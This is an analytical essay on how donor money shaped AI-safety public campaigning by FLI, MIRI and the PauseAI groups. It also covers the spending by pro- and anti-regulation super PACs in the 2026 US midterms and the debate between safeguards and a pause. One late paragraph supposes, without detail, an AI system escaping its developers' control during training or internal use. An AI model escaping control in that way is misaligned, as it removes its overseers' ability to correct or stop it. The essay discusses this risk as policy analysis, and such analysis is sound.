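Measured in dollars, these donors changed the mix only a little. Before 2021 almost nobody paid for public campaigns about AI risk. By 2025 FLI and the groups that SFF and other donors fund were probably spending about $18 million a year on them. Research and expert policy work received roughly half a billion dollars that year, so campaigners got a few percent of the field's money. Spending on public pressure grew much more in 2026, when people worried about AI put tens of millions of dollars into the US midterm elections, though most of that money came from other donors.

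### Spending before and after

All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and expert policy | 4.5 from SFF; Coefficient Giving unknown | up to 43 from SFF and Lightspeed; Coefficient Giving unknown | 350 to 525 | 1,000 to 1,800 expected |
| Public campaigns | under 0.5 | 0.1 to 10 | 8 to 41, best guess 18 | 10 to 40, best guess 17 |
| Anthropic's gifts for public education and policy | none | none | none | 40 |
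| Election spending by groups that favour AI regulation | none found | none found | none found | 44 |

The table combines research and expert policy in one row because most funders publish no separate totals for them. The lower figures for 2025 and 2026 are Coefficient Giving's own. The higher figures are sums for the five largest funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, using SFF's actual 2026 Main Round instead of the *Bulletin*'s forecast. Coefficient Giving's recent announcements give no comparable totals for 2020 or 2023, so the table cannot show how fast research funding grew before 2025.

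FLI spent at most $468,809 on public campaigns in 2020, which was its total spending that year according to ProPublica. In 2023, it spent at least the estimated cost of the pause letter and at most about $9.8 million, which is its $16.3 million of expenses minus the $6.5 million that it probably passed to Lightcone Foundation.

The 2025 floor combines FLI's marketing, SFF's awards to MIRI and Encode, and about half a million dollars for the pause groups. The ceiling adds all of FLI's grants and SFF's awards to borderline groups. It leaves out the pause groups' own spending because FLI's grants paid for much of it, and that money would be counted twice. The best guess assumes that a quarter of FLI's grants went to campaigners. Nobody outside FLI can check that assumption, which affects the total more than any other.

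FLI's accounts for 2026 do not exist yet, so the estimates for that year are based on its advertising budget of up to $8 million, SFF's grant list, and the assumption that FLI's other grants stayed at their 2025 level. They leave out whatever ControlAI spent in Britain and whatever MIRI spent from its reserves.

The best guesses are that public campaigns received about 3 percent of the field's money in 2025 and about 1 percent in 2026. The drop may be an accounting artefact, because Coefficient Giving counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it commits the money. If grantees spend only a third of the 2026 commitments that year, the campaigns' 2026 share is about 3 percent, though the same correction would also raise the 2025 share. Adding the election money and Anthropic's gifts brings the 2026 share to about 5 percent.

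*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* similarly puts advocacy at less than 3 percent of AI safety funding, even though it counts direct work with legislators as well as public persuasion. The post is by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025. The group's director had estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, but the former employee thinks five to one is more realistic. According to the post, more than ten fellowships trained people for research and none trained them for advocacy.

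### The gift came in 2021 and the advertising in 2026

Buterin's gift was probably not the only cause of FLI's turn to public campaigning. After FLI sold the coins he gave, it announced research fellowships rather than a campaign. The pause letter came almost two years after the gift, and large-scale advertising almost five years after it.

The gift paid for staff in the meantime. FLI reported no salaries in 2020. Its best-paid employee in 2021 was a director of US and international policy, so its early hiring favoured inside tactics. ProPublica shows about $2.1 million in pay for 2022, when the payroll included a director of communications. FLI therefore had a professional team when GPT-4 appeared and could publish a letter within eight days.

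FLI could probably have published the letter that made it famous with less money. In 2015 it had no payroll, and its letter on research priorities still attracted leading scientists. But without the coins it could not have spent $8 million on television and online advertisements for its 2026 campaigns, because that is more than half of everything donors gave it between 2014 and 2020.

### Other explanations for the turn

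ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and introduced AI to people outside the field. This gave people who wanted to warn the public an audience they had lacked in 2021, when FLI had plenty of money but GPT-3 was known mainly to programmers. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI without a grant a few months after ChatGPT's release.

Public opinion explains the timing less well, because polls had found wide support for a pause since 2023, before FLI bought any large advertising campaign. In 2026 people began to care more, and politicians noticed. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertising about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. A change of that size is hard to invent, but Tech Oversight has a reason to make it look dramatic, since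 it campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message.

Those candidates already knew, without FLI's help, that voters were angry. Most of their advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and a few warned about AI's dangers. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which concerned buildings in their own area, not the risk of human extinction.

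Faster progress in AI is the most convincing alternative to donor money as a cause, since it affected people who had no donor in common. Anthropic said in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and several incidents with AI systems followed later in the year. But faster progress also made research look more urgent, and Coefficient Giving's commitments rose steeply over the same period. If faster progress increased every kind of spending, it would not by itself have changed the mix.

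AI progress can still change what a particular organisation does if it persuades staff that their old plan will not work in time, as happened at MIRI.

### How MIRI gave up on research first

MIRI is the oldest organisation in the field. For most of its history its staff worked on the mathematics of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its designers intend. In late 2020 it announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort, though MIRI had no replacement ready.

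In March 2023, a week after FLI published the pause letter, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The response surprised people at MIRI, who had long assumed that nobody in government would take such a proposal seriously.

Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in January 2024 that it would now put policy first, communication with a broad audience second and research third. The policy work aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. A few months later the communications team said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If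 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that became a bestseller.

Most of the money behind this change was given before the change happened. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, to cover two years. In spring 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million, with limits on how much MIRI could spend each year until 2025, and Buterin gave his $3.8 million in ether. All three donors gave while MIRI was still primarily a research institute. MIRI did not need another public fundraiser until late 2025, so it could run its new strategy for almost two years without asking anyone to fund it. SFF's matching pledge in 2025 was the first large award that a funder in this group made knowing about the new strategy.

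Much the same happened at FLI. In 2021, cryptocurrency donors gave large, mostly unrestricted sums to organisations that did or funded research, and the leaders of those organisations later decided to address the public. Grant lists are therefore also a limited guide to tactics. A researcher who sorted the 2021 gifts by purpose would have put nearly all of them under research and missed the largest source of money for the later campaigns.

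MIRI appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list only as the charity that receives money for two research projects, AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. Together the projects got $851,000, of which Moskovitz gave $674,000. The list includes no award for MIRI's campaign to stop superintelligence.

Other established groups changed their tactics less. The Center for AI Safety began with research and training, and still does research. It published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, and by November 2026 it was organising signatures against Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of inside tactics, helped to build the organisation with early support. Tallinn gave it $135,000 in SFF's 2026 round, with a matching pledge of $357,000.

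### Which groups needed these donors?

PauseAI Global would have existed without this money, because volunteers founded it before it had significant income. It would probably have stayed a network of volunteers without FLI's grants. Without SFF's 2026 award, it would have had to dismiss much of its new executive team or quickly find another rich donor.

PauseAI US came closer to closing, at the end of 2024, but Greg Colbourn kept it going by donating bitcoin. No institution had advised him. PauseAI France could probably have survived without any of these donors.

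The Center for AI Policy shut down when other funders declined to support it, although SFF had done so more than once. Its staff lobbied Congress for a licensing system with independent audits and spoke openly about catastrophic risk, but it was not a pause group. In two years they held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted their changes to draft bills.

Its former employee partly blames the group itself, saying it hired too quickly, had too little technical expertise, and lost two founding team members after disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funding told the former employee that these failings mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. According to the post, the group was also harder to fund because it was a 501(c)(4), and donor-advised funds, foundations and corporate matching programmes often cannot give to such bodies. The former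 employee estimates that this rules out about 38 percent of American giving.

This case suggests that advocacy groups often needed SFF's money and that it was not always enough. It also weakens the idea that other donors would have stepped in if SFF and FLI had not existed. Someone stepped in for PauseAI US, but nobody did for the Center for AI Policy, even though it had more access to Congress and a milder demand.

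The total depends most on what FLI would have done without the gift. On its previous income of about $2 million a year, it could have published letters and kept a few people in Washington and Brussels. The five-state advertising campaign, most of the grants and a conference for 650 people would not have happened. Of the estimated $18 million spent on public campaigns in 2025, roughly $12 million depended on the donated coins.

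### Did other funders follow?

Very few other donors have followed Tallinn's way of giving. Coefficient Giving has expanded its funding for inside tactics, but no grant to a protest group has appeared under its name. The clearest case of a new donor is Moskovitz, who gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global. He reached the group through SFF's Recommenders, so Tallinn influenced his giving more by building SFF than by example.

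Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give $600 million between them in 2026, but there is no sign that either is funding public pressure on a large scale. If they spent an eighth of that money on marketing and communications, as FLI budgeted for 2025, they would add $75 million to public campaigns, several times the total estimate in the table.

In 2026, a different group of donors started paying for outside tactics by giving to election campaigns. They were mostly Americans who work in technology, many of them at AI companies.

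### The election money of 2026

The new spending began with the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single federal law to override state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its founders hoped that candidates would avoid the subject of regulation for fear of having that money spent against them.

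Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, built Public First Action to oppose it. This 501(c)(4) has three associated super PACs, one for each party and one for both. By June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of that in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million in February and nothing more by June. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* notes that nobody can confirm the total, because the group does not have to publish its accounts during the campaign.

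Much of that money could not go to elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had restricted its gift to public education and policy work. Until then, journalists had assumed Anthropic was paying for the super PACs, and neither organisation had corrected them. The misunderstanding probably helped, since candidates who believed Anthropic would answer any attack had less reason to fear Leading the Future. Anthropic later gave another $20 million on the same terms.

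Education can be hard to distinguish from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not necessarily count as political activity because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Individuals filled part of the gap, and the restriction on Anthropic's gift did not apply to its staff. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a record of the network's disclosed donors, lists $3.15 million from Anthropic's employees by June, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The largest source on the list is Public First Action itself, which gave at least $7.5 million and does not name its donors. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted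 $186,000 from Anthropic's staff to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's main AI safety law, and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote California's.

Leading the Future, meanwhile, faded. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees revolted. An adviser to Conway said that Conway regretted giving at all. The PAC reported no new donations for the third quarter, and by mid-October it and its affiliates had spent only $28.4 million. It ended the election with just over $20 million unspent.

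*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker's total of $79 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported $48 million from safety groups and individual donors by mid-October. That figure includes direct gifts to candidates and overlaps with the $44.4 million, so the two cannot be added together.

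Groups that barely existed a year earlier spent about as much on one election as FLI, the field's richest campaigner, spent on all its work in 2025.

### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reports that super PACs on the safety side spent $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. The $19 million is about what FLI spent on all its own activities in 2025. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for aggressive federal regulation, so the industry's $8 million helped another supporter of regulation win.

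The general election in November went much better for the supporters of regulation, as Gage's results show:

| Network | Disclosed backers | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, the Brockmans | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic's staff, Public First Action | Binding safeguards for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
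| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | Make the industry's money a liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies | All six candidates it opposed lost |

These records reflect a strong year for Democrats more than anything about AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had eleven victories between them, involving ten candidates because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. Public First supported both parties, and its results split along party lines almost exactly as expected if its money had made no difference.

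In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives another reason to distrust success rates. Industry super PACs spread small sums among candidates who were going to win anyway, then report the share of their candidates who won. In competitive races, most of the crypto and AI industries' money went to candidates who lost.

An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and conclude that AI's effect on the results is unclear. Their conclusion is more credible because Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and would gain from a stronger claim.

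It is easier to show that money did not stop people from talking about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in several important races. Leading the Future's advertisements did not end that anger, and in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling the PAC's candidate "Data Center Darline".

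### Did the earlier donors make the election spending possible?

The records do not show that these donors paid for the election spending, and US law barred the most important of them from doing so. Foreign nationals such as Tallinn and Buterin may not spend money on American elections unless they are permanent US residents, and FLI may not because it is a charity. Moskovitz is American and could have given, but neither he nor FLI nor Tallinn is among the named donors to Public First's super PACs. Any of them could have funded Public First Action's educational work without being named, so their absence from the list rules them out only as funders of the election spending.

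The new donors' explanations suggest that they were responding to the AI industry's political spending. Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular". Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw what the same PAC, Leading the Future, was doing. He remembered 2024, when crypto companies had spent so heavily that candidates were afraid to cross them. Neither man mentioned a protest, an open letter or an advertisement by FLI. Leading the Future seems to have done more than any campaigner to persuade worried people in technology to spend money on politics.

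There are two less direct connections, the first through legislation. Wiener became the safety PACs' best-known ally because of SB 1047, and the bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, which have both received money through SFF. Donors who wanted to reward a politician for supporting AI safety needed one who had already done so, and SFF's grantees had helped Wiener become one. It is uncertain how much they helped, because Wiener had written bills on many contentious subjects and might have taken up this one without them.

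The other connection is the American Federation of Teachers, which backs Guardrails Alliance and whose president helped draft FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration. FLI had set out to bring this kind of organisation into the debate. But teachers' unions have spent on elections for decades, and AI in schools would have concerned this union even if the New Orleans meeting had never happened.

Later spending by others overshadowed the earlier donors more than it proved them right. FLI spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to campaign, and then people with no connection to it spent as much in nine months. Without the cryptocurrency donated to FLI, there would have been fewer protests and no coalition of Bannon and Sanders, but very likely almost the same super PACs.

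### Safeguards or a pause?

The election money also funded support for a different demand. Anthropic set out the safeguards it wants when it announced its second gift. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and protect the models from theft. Governments would be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, ultimately, slow or block the deployment of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

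Under a pause, a company that wanted to train a model far more capable than any that exists would have to show that the work was safe, and it could not begin until scientists and governments agreed that such a model could be safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company could train the model, test it and argue with an evaluator about the results. A government that wanted to stop the release would need evidence that this particular model was dangerous.

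This difference matters most for the risk that the pause groups fear most, which is that an AI system could escape its developers' control. If that could happen during training or while the developers use the system inside the company, blocking deployment might come too late. The dispute is also partly about how good the tests are, because if researchers can reliably detect dangerous abilities first, safeguards would prevent much of the harm and let people keep the benefits.

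The two camps also disagree about China. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips so that the United States keeps its lead, while the pause groups want a treaty between the two countries. A government can tighten controls and negotiate at the same time, as governments have done with weapons, but a country that thinks it is ahead in AI has less reason to stop developing it.

Safeguards such as independent testing, tracking of computing power and a legal right to block a model would also be useful to a government that later decided on a pause. But politicians may adopt them, declare the problem solved and lose interest in the stronger measures the pause groups want. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that advocates already disagree openly about whether to press developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead.

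The halt did come up in the election, however. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. A group allied with the industry spent about $1 million to help his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, who lost.
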